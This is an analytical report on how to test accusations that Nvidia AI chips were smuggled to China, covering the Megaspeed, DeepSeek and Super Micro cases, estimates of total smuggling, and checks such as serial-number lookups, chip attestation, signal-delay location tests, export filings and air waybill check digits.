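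A week before that statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Commerce had stopped work on the case after Nvidia intervened. Both accounts could be true if Commerce stopped and the Justice Department continued.

Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off and that Huang was "not as important" there as she made out. Bloomberg then found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Both claims may be true. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server builder in California, which could have kept selling after Nvidia stopped. Some goods ordered before June may also have arrived later. Nvidia's and Aivres's invoices would show who sold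 the chips and when.

The US added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in late November 2026, an administrative decision that required less proof than a conviction would. C4ADS found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, but this does not establish where any chips are.

Megaspeed also provides cloud services to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). Chinese customers could therefore explain much of the company's growth even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The import records are good evidence that chips reached Southeast Asia, but showing that any went on to China would require a second shipping record or a chip found there.

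### DeepSeek and the "phantom data centers"

Early in 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US was investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used third parties in Singapore to get around the chip controls. Weeks later Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. The Tom's Hardware headline *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek* linked the two stories and named DeepSeek as the recipient before investigators had established which country the servers ended up in. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said his government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to Fortune (2025).

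Some of the suspicion about Singapore arose because Nvidia's accounts listed Singapore as the company's second-largest source of revenue in 2024. Nvidia replied that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue in fiscal 2025. The billing address on a genuine invoice may therefore be weak evidence of where the goods went.

On 10 December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported the more specific claim that DeepSeek had obtained "several thousand" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* notes that the story rested on six unnamed sources. They described shell companies in Southeast Asia that bought servers and assembled them into data centres. After the server builders' inspectors approved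 the sites, the companies allegedly took the servers apart and sent them to China in pieces, some in suitcases, according to DigiTimes.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

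"Far-fetched" was a poor description even when Nvidia made its statement. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen cites a December 2024 investigation, also by The Information, which found that smugglers facing an inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines. In March 2026, prosecutors brought the charges over dummy servers in Company-1's warehouses. They date the work with the hair dryer to about a week after Nvidia's statement.

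Those charges make it more believable that smugglers could get past inspectors, but they only weakly support the claim about DeepSeek, because another buyer could have used the same method. The six sources may all have heard one story, just as the three CIA reports on Niger all described one set of papers. It would help to know how many of the six saw the chips themselves. Neither side has published a serial number or shipping record that would settle the matter.

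### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) found that Chinese firms controlled two of Nvidia's partners, RiCloud AI and Aivres. Its reporters used corporate filings and court records, and C4ADS did the analysis.

RiCloud, in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen-based company listed in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026) adds in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. Deutscher puts Agencia's profit for the previous year at $609,000.

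A whisky importer is an unusual customer for 2,400 AI chips, and its profit would cover about half of 1% of the lease. An inspector would have good reason to ask where the servers are and who pays for them. The lease does not show either, or that the servers have been delivered. The executive's degree is even weaker evidence, because it has no connection to a particular shipment.

Aivres used the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until the US put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023. The listing did not cover Aivres. The New York Times found from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Megaspeed and Aolani received the computers in Malaysia, according to Kommersant. Adding Aivres's exports to Megaspeed's imports would therefore count some machines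 twice.

Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but a commentator quoted by Asia Times says it no longer is. The date of any change in ownership matters because US licensing rules depend on where a company's parent is headquartered.

The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) points out. A sale with links to China may still be legal. Aivres earlier sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips that ended up with a company in Jakarta, which rented them to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. The seller had links to China and the user was Chinese, but the chips were in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

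### How analysts estimate total smuggling

An allegation that a state obtained 100,000 chips raises the question of whether smugglers could have moved that many. No customs office counts smuggled chips, so analysts have to extrapolate from detected cases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a simulation in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and working cloud companies buy large lots and send part of them on. The researchers gave a range of values to each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, and the simulation drew from those ranges many times to produce a spread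 of totals.

They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

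- **Diversion.** The researchers added up alleged cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated reports, and scaled up for smuggling that nobody detected. If known cases come to 100,000 and people detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 400,000. At a detection rate of 10%, it is a million. This route gave a median of about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. This gave about 700,000.

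The detection rate matters most, and it is close to a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

Estimating the number of chips from their dollar value adds uncertainty. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025, with racks selling for around $489,000, according to PC Gamer. At that price and eight chips a rack, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes a mix of chip models and estimates about 24,000.

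A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, CNAS's work inspired Epoch AI's resale model, and all three drew on many of the same news reports.

Customs figures are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of it.

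### Testing the Xinjiang figure

The 115,000 chips in the Xinjiang plans, which Bloomberg published in 2025, were from Hopper, the H100's generation, so they amount to roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents.

World supply in 2025 has to be estimated, and sales are a fair substitute for production because buyers were taking nearly everything the factories made. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales from 2022 through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had grown at that rate in all four years, 2025 would account for about 62% of the total, or roughly 12 million.

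| Compared with | H100-equivalents | The 115,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China in 2025, low estimate | 189,000 | 61% |
| Smuggled to China in 2025, median | 480,000 | 24% |
| Smuggled to China in 2025, high estimate | 1,289,000 | 9% |
| Sold worldwide in 2025 | About 12 million | About 1% |

World supply was clearly large enough for the plans. The smuggling estimates also leave room for them, but less than the table suggests, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Its medians imply around 140,000 smuggled Hopper chips in 2024 and a similar number in 2025. The Xinjiang data centres would have needed about 40% of the two-year total, and the Yiwu compound alone nearly 30%. That is possible, but a large share of a scattered black market would have had to go to a few desert sites. The officials' doubts were reasonable, and a smaller or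 later delivery is easier to believe than the full plan.

This test works only for large claims. DeepSeek's "several thousand" Blackwells would be a few per cent of the 2025 median, so the claim passes easily, but an invented order of the same size would too.

Judging the Megaspeed allegation plausible because it fits Epoch AI's total is partly circular, since that total includes the missing Megaspeed chips. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The missing Megaspeed chips account for 111,000 of these and the Super Micro case for 141,000, together nearly 90% of the list.

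## What manufacturers' records can confirm

To test an accusation about a few hundred chips, investigators can go to the manufacturers; they cannot do it with an estimate of total smuggling. Manufacturers can usually tell whether a particular chip exists and who first bought it, but they often know much less about where it went afterwards.

### What the companies know about a chip

Nvidia gives each data-centre chip a serial number. The server builder gives the finished machine its own serial number and records which chips went into it. Both companies keep sales and shipping records and files on the buyers they approved. After the sale, they may hear of a chip again only if somebody wants it repaired or pays for software support.

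Each recent chip also contains its own secret cryptographic key. In a check called attestation, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the verifier tests that reply against a certificate from the manufacturer. Anyone can copy a serial number onto a sticker or an invoice, but copying the key would require breaking into the hardware. A correct reply is therefore very good evidence that a real chip is switched on somewhere. It does not establish who owns the chip or where it is, since the chip may be replying over a network from another country.

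| Record | Who keeps it | What happens when the first buyer resells |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Chip designer and server builder | The number stays valid, but the owner's name beside it is out of date |
| Sales and shipping ledger | Each seller, for its own sales | It stops |
| Approved-buyer file | Chip designer and server builder | It stops, unless the new owner also applies |
| Warranty and repair history | The company that does the repairs | It continues only if the new owner makes a claim |
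| Software support | The company that sells the support | It continues only if the new owner signs up |
| Cryptographic key | The chip itself; the designer holds the certificate | It still works, whoever owns the chip |

Megaspeed's purchases show how soon a chip designer can lose track of its chips. Nvidia says it cut the company off in June 2025 and that the Commerce Department has since let it send replacement parts. Yet Stanciuc reports that the imports Bloomberg found after the cut-off included at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November. If a server builder sold them to Megaspeed, Nvidia could truthfully have told an investigator that its own records showed no sale of those chips to Megaspeed.

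Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Anyone who relied on that count might have dismissed genuine invoices as fakes. The 50,000 uncounted chips may be the same ones that were missing from Megaspeed's sites, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

### Checking a list of serial numbers

Suppose an accuser publishes 800 serial numbers and alleges that the Malaysian data-centre company passed those chips to a foreign defence ministry. An investigator could work through the list like this:

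1. Save the original file and look for repeated numbers, numbers of the wrong length and numbers that belong to some other part, such as a power supply.
2. Ask Nvidia who first bought each chip and when, without mentioning the Malaysian company. An open question is harder to answer to order than "Did this company buy them?"
3. Ask the server builder which machine each chip went into, and who bought the machine.
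4. Compare the dates. A chip that left the factory in June cannot have been in a crate in March.
5. Ask whoever should have the chips now to show some of them working.

Nvidia's records often stop at a distributor or server builder, so the second and third steps are each incomplete without the other. The answers then fall into four groups.

Some of the serial numbers may never have been issued. If the manufacturer's records are complete, those entries are false, but they could be typing errors. That is plausible for a number that differs from a real one by a single digit, but not for 200 numbers from a series that Nvidia never used. Even then, the accuser may not be the forger. The replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly had serial-number stickers, so an honest witness could copy a false number from a replica.

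Other numbers may belong to a different customer, such as a university in Germany. This is the hardest result to interpret, because records nearly always list smuggled chips as belonging to someone other than the person who has them. The accuser may have copied the numbers from a photograph, or the university may have sold its servers and the Malaysian company may have bought them second-hand. The investigator should ask the university to switch the chips on and have them respond to a challenge. If the chips respond from the university's machine room, the accuser's entries are wrong. If the university cannot find them, the accusation becomes more believable.

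If the ledgers show that the Malaysian company bought a chip, that supports the claims that the chip existed and that it left the seller, but not the claim about the ministry. The company's ordinary packing list would contain the same numbers, and anyone who had seen that list could copy them under a new heading. A match is better evidence when few people could have known the numbers, so the investigator should find out who had them. Those people may include staff at the seller, such as the Nvidia manager charged in Taiwan.

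Finally, some chips may have gone back to the manufacturer. If a chip went back before the ministry supposedly received it, the entry is false, though the accuser may just have used an old inventory. A repair record can also support the accusation. If a chip sold to Malaysia came in for repair from an address in the ministry's country, somebody there had it, and whoever sent it in was not trying to prove anything.

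The mix of results is usually more informative than any single serial number. In a hypothetical case, 712 of the 800 chips went to the Malaysian company, 80 went to other customers, five were returned and three never existed. The three could be typing errors, and the five returns are unremarkable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, 800 chips would need three or four replacements a year.

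If the 80 make up ten complete servers that one firm bought, the Malaysian company may have acquired those machines second-hand. If they come from 80 different servers with dozens of owners, it is much harder to explain how they ended up in one delivery, and they were more likely copied from photographs or sales listings.

A forged document can list serial numbers that all match the manufacturer's records. Smugglers have reportedly copied real serial numbers onto other machines, and a forger can copy them onto an invoice more easily. The manufacturer's records can expose numbers the forger made up, but not real ones copied from the right customer's file.

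### How many chips to examine

Looking up 800 numbers in a database takes little effort, so there is no reason to check only some of them. Sampling is useful when each check takes more work, for example when technicians have to find a chip and switch it on.

Suppose 10% of the entries in a long list are false. A random check then has a 90% chance of landing on a true entry, and the chance that two checks both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance that 29 checks all miss the false entries is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, so 29 random checks will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

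| Share of the list that is false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of entries that are false, so a 5% share requires about 60. Short lists need somewhat fewer checks, because each entry examined leaves fewer that could be false.

These numbers hold only if a check always recognises a false entry. A ledger lookup will pass a false entry that uses a real serial number copied from the right customer. If half of the false entries are of that kind and the investigator relies only on lookups, a list that is 10% false behaves like one that is 5% false, and the investigator needs 59 checks instead of 29. If all of the false entries are of that kind, lookups will find none of them.

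The investigator also has to choose the 29 entries at random, because an accuser or a company defending itself will pick entries that support its own case.

A clean sample of 29 makes it unlikely that as much as 10% of the list is false, but it doesn't prove that the whole list is true. If 20 of 800 entries were bad, a sample of that size would include none of them about half the time. That may not matter if the question is whether the ministry got any chips at all, but it would matter if 20 chips put a state over a cap on holdings. A single bad entry doesn't prove that the list was fabricated.

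### How good the checks are

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to check whether exported chips are where they should be. They consider three kinds of evader: well-funded state-linked bodies, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. A check rated "high" is difficult for any of them to evade, while one moderately well-funded evader acting alone could defeat a check rated "low".

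| Check | Rating | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Staff time, though software could do much of the reading | Forged papers and layers of companies |
| Site inspection | High | Travel, trained inspectors and access to private premises | Staging, and no reliable list of what should be there |
| Video inspection | Medium | Cameras and a secure link | Synthetic or manipulated video |
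| Random return request | High | Secure storage and trained staff at US diplomatic posts | Swapped serial numbers, replicas, and no register of owners yet |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Works only on chips that are running and connected |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not the results of trials. Nobody yet uses random returns or signal delay to enforce export controls, so the high ratings for those methods are predictions. The high rating for site inspections also needs qualifying after the Super Micro case, because an inspector who only reads labels is doing something closer to a document check. Avellar and Grunewald cite that case themselves, and they want inspectors to check visitors' and hosts' credentials against names submitted in advance, look for tampered labels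 and test whether the equipment works.

Cost is the other problem with inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and old technology, and the $450 million that the administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper check has found something suspicious. Live video is one such check. An auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code invented on the spot. A prerecorded video could not meet these requests, but software that generates video in real time might.

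A random return request is simpler. The authority picks a serial number and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who has secretly shipped the chip abroad will struggle to get it back in time. Data centres already swap out broken chips, so the burden should be small, and the Bureau could lend a replacement while it examines the original. Staff receiving the chip would need to recognise a replica or a changed serial number, and the authority would first need a register of who owns what. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

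These methods were all designed to catch smugglers, but an innocent owner could use them too. If the Malaysian company sends in 29 randomly chosen chips within two days, and each one authenticates with its own key, it is very hard to believe that all 800 are in a ministry's basement. The ministry is in a worse position because it cannot send in chips it never had, and an inspection of one empty building would leave its other buildings unsearched. Its best defence is for the chips on the list to be found elsewhere.

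That defence works only if the accusation is specific. If the accuser alleges only that the ministry has "about 800" chips and gives no serial numbers, no one can tell which chips to return or switch on.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it can be at most about 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and needs a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with its key, so a different machine closer to the server cannot answer for it.

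A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one. Networks get congested, signals take indirect routes, and an owner can delay a reply on purpose, so the same 26 milliseconds might come from a chip in Kuala Lumpur. A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming ordinary network speeds, which are slower than the physical limit, but may then judge a chip on an unusually fast private line to be closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that anyone who controls the servers sending the challenges could falsify the measurements. They suggest placing many such servers near high-risk countries and requiring owners to register each chip at a particular site.

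The location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. It also could not reliably separate Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait. When a ministry is accused, the check can place a chip in the right city without showing whose building it is in.

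Timing also limits the method. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a location check, and a response today does not show where the chip was last year unless somebody was already taking measurements and kept the results. Nobody was taking them for most of the sales now in dispute.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has begun to build such a record with Fleet Intelligence, a free tool introduced in 2025 that runs a small program on the owner's server. According to Converge Digest, the program sends data on each chip, including its power draw, temperature and workload, to an Nvidia cloud service, which checks the chip's integrity cryptographically. The tool also uses communication delay to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

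On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery. Coverage is still thin, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

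The requirement may work mainly because customers want to keep buying. Before the announcement, a Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a similar condition for cloud companies there seeking official partner status. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. A smuggler who has already taken delivery doesn't have that incentive. Partner status also doesn't show that a company is trustworthy, since Megaspeed still had it in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company.

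Fleet Intelligence's past reports would be the most useful data it could provide for checking a disputed trail. If the Malaysian company's chips had reported from the same site every day for a year, an invoice showing them leaving in the sixth month would be very hard to defend. A gap in the reports would be ambiguous, because a server can stop reporting during a move, a repair or a diversion.

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking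 Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the conversation. The claim that tracking is feasible is easier to believe, because engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and Nvidia now offers its own tool.

The committee's version does not require location checks. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the people being inspected can prepare. The Super Micro case supports her objection, because people need some warning to stage an audit on that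 scale. She also criticises the deadline, which gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December. Even if the act took effect quickly, it would do little to help check accusations about chips sold in 2024 or 2025, because those chips left the factory before anyone had to track them.

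### Whether to believe the manufacturer

Nvidia has a reason to deny that a forbidden buyer has its chips, because admitting that a customer diverted them could bring penalties, tighter rules and lost sales. A confirmation is therefore better evidence than a denial. The same applies to server builders.

Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are a reason for caution about manufacturers' records. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia had told Washington it visited eight data-centre operators, and that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. The operators could be mistaken, or Megaspeed's machines could have been there under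 another company's name, but a count is hard to rely on when two of its eight sites are in doubt. According to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), US officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also has a personal conflict in this case. The board opened an independent investigation after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. This is not evidence that anybody altered a sales record, but it gives outsiders good grounds to want more than Nvidia's word about this customer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, Nvidia is appointing a new compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board. The new chief will be able to go to the board without going through Huang, but will still not be independent of the company.

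EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. Prosecutors running a criminal case often want other agencies to stand back. Critics would also be claiming too much if they treated the pause as evidence that Nvidia can stop an investigation. Nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed by 11 November 2026.

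A foreign government accused by the US of holding forbidden chips will have a different reason to distrust Nvidia's confirmation of the serial numbers. US investigators can demand Nvidia's records, as they did over Megaspeed, so the accused government will see the, charge and the proof as coming from the same side. Attestation does not fully solve this, because Nvidia also issues the certificates needed to verify a chip's response. Random returns would be worse, since the accused government would have to hand over its chips to the US embassy.

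Outside auditors are the usual remedy. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system, not yet in place, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security would accredit private firms to inspect sites and examine records. It would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but auditors who need Washington's approval to work would not reassure Beijing. Megaspeed has instead retained an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The accused company is paying for this census, but it could still be useful if the law firm published serial numbers and let others pick chips to test, because then nobody would need to trust the firm's total.

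Giving both sides access to the manufacturers' answers would go further. The accuser and the accused could each name an expert, and the two experts could submit the list together to Nvidia and the server builder and receive the answers at the same time. Nvidia has fair reasons to keep its full customer records from competitors, but it would not have to disclose them. If a listed unit was sold to someone else, "not this buyer" would be enough at first, and an auditor bound to secrecy could follow up with the real owner. An international chip register would be more permanent, but governments would have to agree to it before a dispute began.

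The two experts could also test Nvidia's answers by mixing 100 more numbers in with the 800, 50 of them invented and 50 taken from servers the experts had examined themselves, without telling Nvidia which were which. If Nvidia named a buyer for an invented number, or had no record of a chip from one of those servers, the experts would know not to rely on its answers about the original 800.

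## Customs, carrier, bank and company records

Nvidia could correctly answer every question about a list of serial numbers without knowing whether the alleged shipment took place. Customs offices, airlines and banks keep their own records of shipments and payments, mostly for reasons unrelated to chips.

Suppose an accuser alleges that the Malaysian company's 100 servers flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 3 March 2026 and went on to a foreign defence ministry. The accuser supplies an invoice for $30 million, a waybill and the transaction number of a US export filing. An investigator can try to match those papers against five outside records.

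| Record | Who holds it | Who may see it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export filing | The US government; the exporter or its agent | Federal agencies; the exporter, for what it filed itself | At least five years for the exporter's papers |
| Import declaration | Customs in the importing country; the importer or its broker | Customs and the importer; in some countries, firms that sell trade data | Set by national law; generally five years for US importers |
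| Air waybill and tracking data | The airline and the forwarders | Sender and receiver; often anyone with the number, for basic tracking | Depends on the airline and national law |
| Payment | Both banks and any bank in between | The account holders; authorities with legal powers | Generally five years for transfers through US banks |
| Company filings | The national registry | Often anyone, sometimes for a fee | Usually many years, even after a company closes |

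### What an export filing contains

A transaction number does not prove that the goods described in a filing were shipped. Exporters normally file before departure, so the number exists before the goods move, and the filer can later change or cancel the filing. The system rejects filings with missing or invalid entries and flags unlikely ones, but it cannot check what is in the crates.

The number is still useful because it should appear in other records. Under the Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026), the exporter must give it to the carrier, and it goes on the waybill. Carriers that file manifests with US customs must also include the number in the manifest, or a code explaining why the cargo was exempt. An investigator who gets the airline's copy of the waybill can therefore compare the numbers without seeing the filing.

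Some other entries help show whether a ministry was the buyer. The exporter has to name the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient abroad as far as anyone knows at the time, and classify it as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or other. State-owned companies count as government entities. If the filing for the 100 servers says "government entity", that is good evidence for the accuser, because an exporter would rarely have a reason to make it up. "Direct consumer" is much weaker evidence for the accused, because an exporter deceived by a front company would choose the same entry.

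A genuine filing may not match the other papers exactly. Its date of export is the scheduled date. If the airline splits a consignment, it can send the parts on several flights within seven days under one filing, so a filing for 100 servers and a waybill for 40 may both be right. Some approved exporters may also file up to five days after departure, though not for every type of shipment.

A server built in Malaysia or Taiwan may have no US filing, because it can reach its buyer without passing through the United States. The missing filing would then prove nothing. But the accuser's servers supposedly left from Los Angeles, so a filing should exist for them.

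*Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), bars exporters from giving the official export filing to a foreign government, a foreign company or a private person for any purpose. A Californian seller that wanted to clear its Malaysian customer of diversion could show its own invoices and packing lists, but not the filing. The commerce secretary can release filings if that serves the national interest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform that would let accredited auditors see the relevant filings.

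Licensed H200 sales to China should leave more US records than most. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its licences require the chips to pass an inspection in the United States before they go to the customer, and that the chips incur a 25% tariff on entry. A genuine licensed sale should therefore have a US import entry and an inspection record as well as an export filing. If the trail for a supposedly licensed sale shows the chips flying straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, either the seller broke the licence terms or the trail is wrong. In the same report, which covers the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue under the H200 licences, so an Nvidia invoice for a completed licensed sale in March would contradict its accounts.

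### The declaration at the other end

Malaysian customs should have a declaration from the importer or its broker, with the goods' description, tariff code, quantity and value. The declaration is a useful check because a different company wrote it for a different government. But the broker probably copied the description from the seller's invoice, so both records can contain the same mistake or lie.

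The Malaysian company can request its own customs declarations and publish them. These would show what it declared, but not whether anything else came in. To check that, customs would have to search its database for the waybill number, the consignee's name and similar goods that arrived around the same date. The search should also cover goods in transit and goods in free-trade zones, which may not need an ordinary import declaration.

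Comparing export and import papers works best when somebody lied on only one of them, as with the 56 servers that Taiwanese customs stopped. An exporter and importer who are working together can give both governments the same false description.

### Waybills, flights and weight

An air waybill is the contract between the airline and the sender, often a forwarder, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. When a forwarder combines several customers' goods, as forwarders commonly do, the airline issues one master waybill to the forwarder, and the forwarder issues a house waybill to each customer, according to *What Is an Air Waybill (AWB)?*, a guide from the logistics software company GoFreight.

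If the accuser's paper is a house waybill, the airline may have no record of its number even if the shipment was real. The investigator first has to ask the forwarder for the master waybill number. The airline can then confirm that a consignment went from one forwarder to another, but it may never have known that the consignment contained servers.

Anyone can track a shipment by entering its master waybill number on the airline's cargo page. A page showing that a consignment left Los Angeles on 3 March and reached Kuala Lumpur is fairly good evidence that something travelled. It isn't evidence that the accuser's invoice belongs to that consignment, because someone could have taken the number from an unrelated shipment. The US export filing also has a field for the master number, but exporters sending goods by air may leave it blank.

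Flight records are less useful. Public flight trackers can show whether a particular aircraft flew that day. A waybill that names a cancelled flight needs an explanation, but the airline may have moved the crates to the next plane. Confirming that the flight operated adds almost no support for the accusation, because a forger could have picked it from a public timetable.

Weight is a better test because airlines check it to set charges and balance the aircraft. A server with eight chips weighs more than 100 kilograms, so 100 of them should weigh over 10 tonnes before packing. If the airline recorded 900 kilograms under that number, the consignment did not contain 100 servers. If it recorded 13 tonnes, the weight is consistent with the story, although 13 tonnes of replicas or photocopiers would have produced the same entry. The export filing also gives a shipping weight, but the exporter supplies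 that figure.

### The last digit of an air waybill number

An IATA air waybill number has 11 digits. The first three identify the airline, the next seven are a serial number, and the last is a check digit that helps detect invalid numbers. According to the Australian Border Force's *Air Waybill Number Validation* (2002), the check digit is the remainder when the serial number is divided by 7.

Dividing the serial number 1234567 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, which becomes the last digit of the waybill number. The full number is the airline's three digits followed by 12345675. If the accuser's waybill ends in 12345678, the number is invalid. No valid number can end in 7, 8 or 9, because dividing by 7 never leaves a remainder above 6.

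The rule catches most typing errors. It misses a wrong digit only when that digit differs from the right one by seven, so 1234560 also has the check digit 5. Someone who made up all eight digits at random would get a valid number one time in ten.

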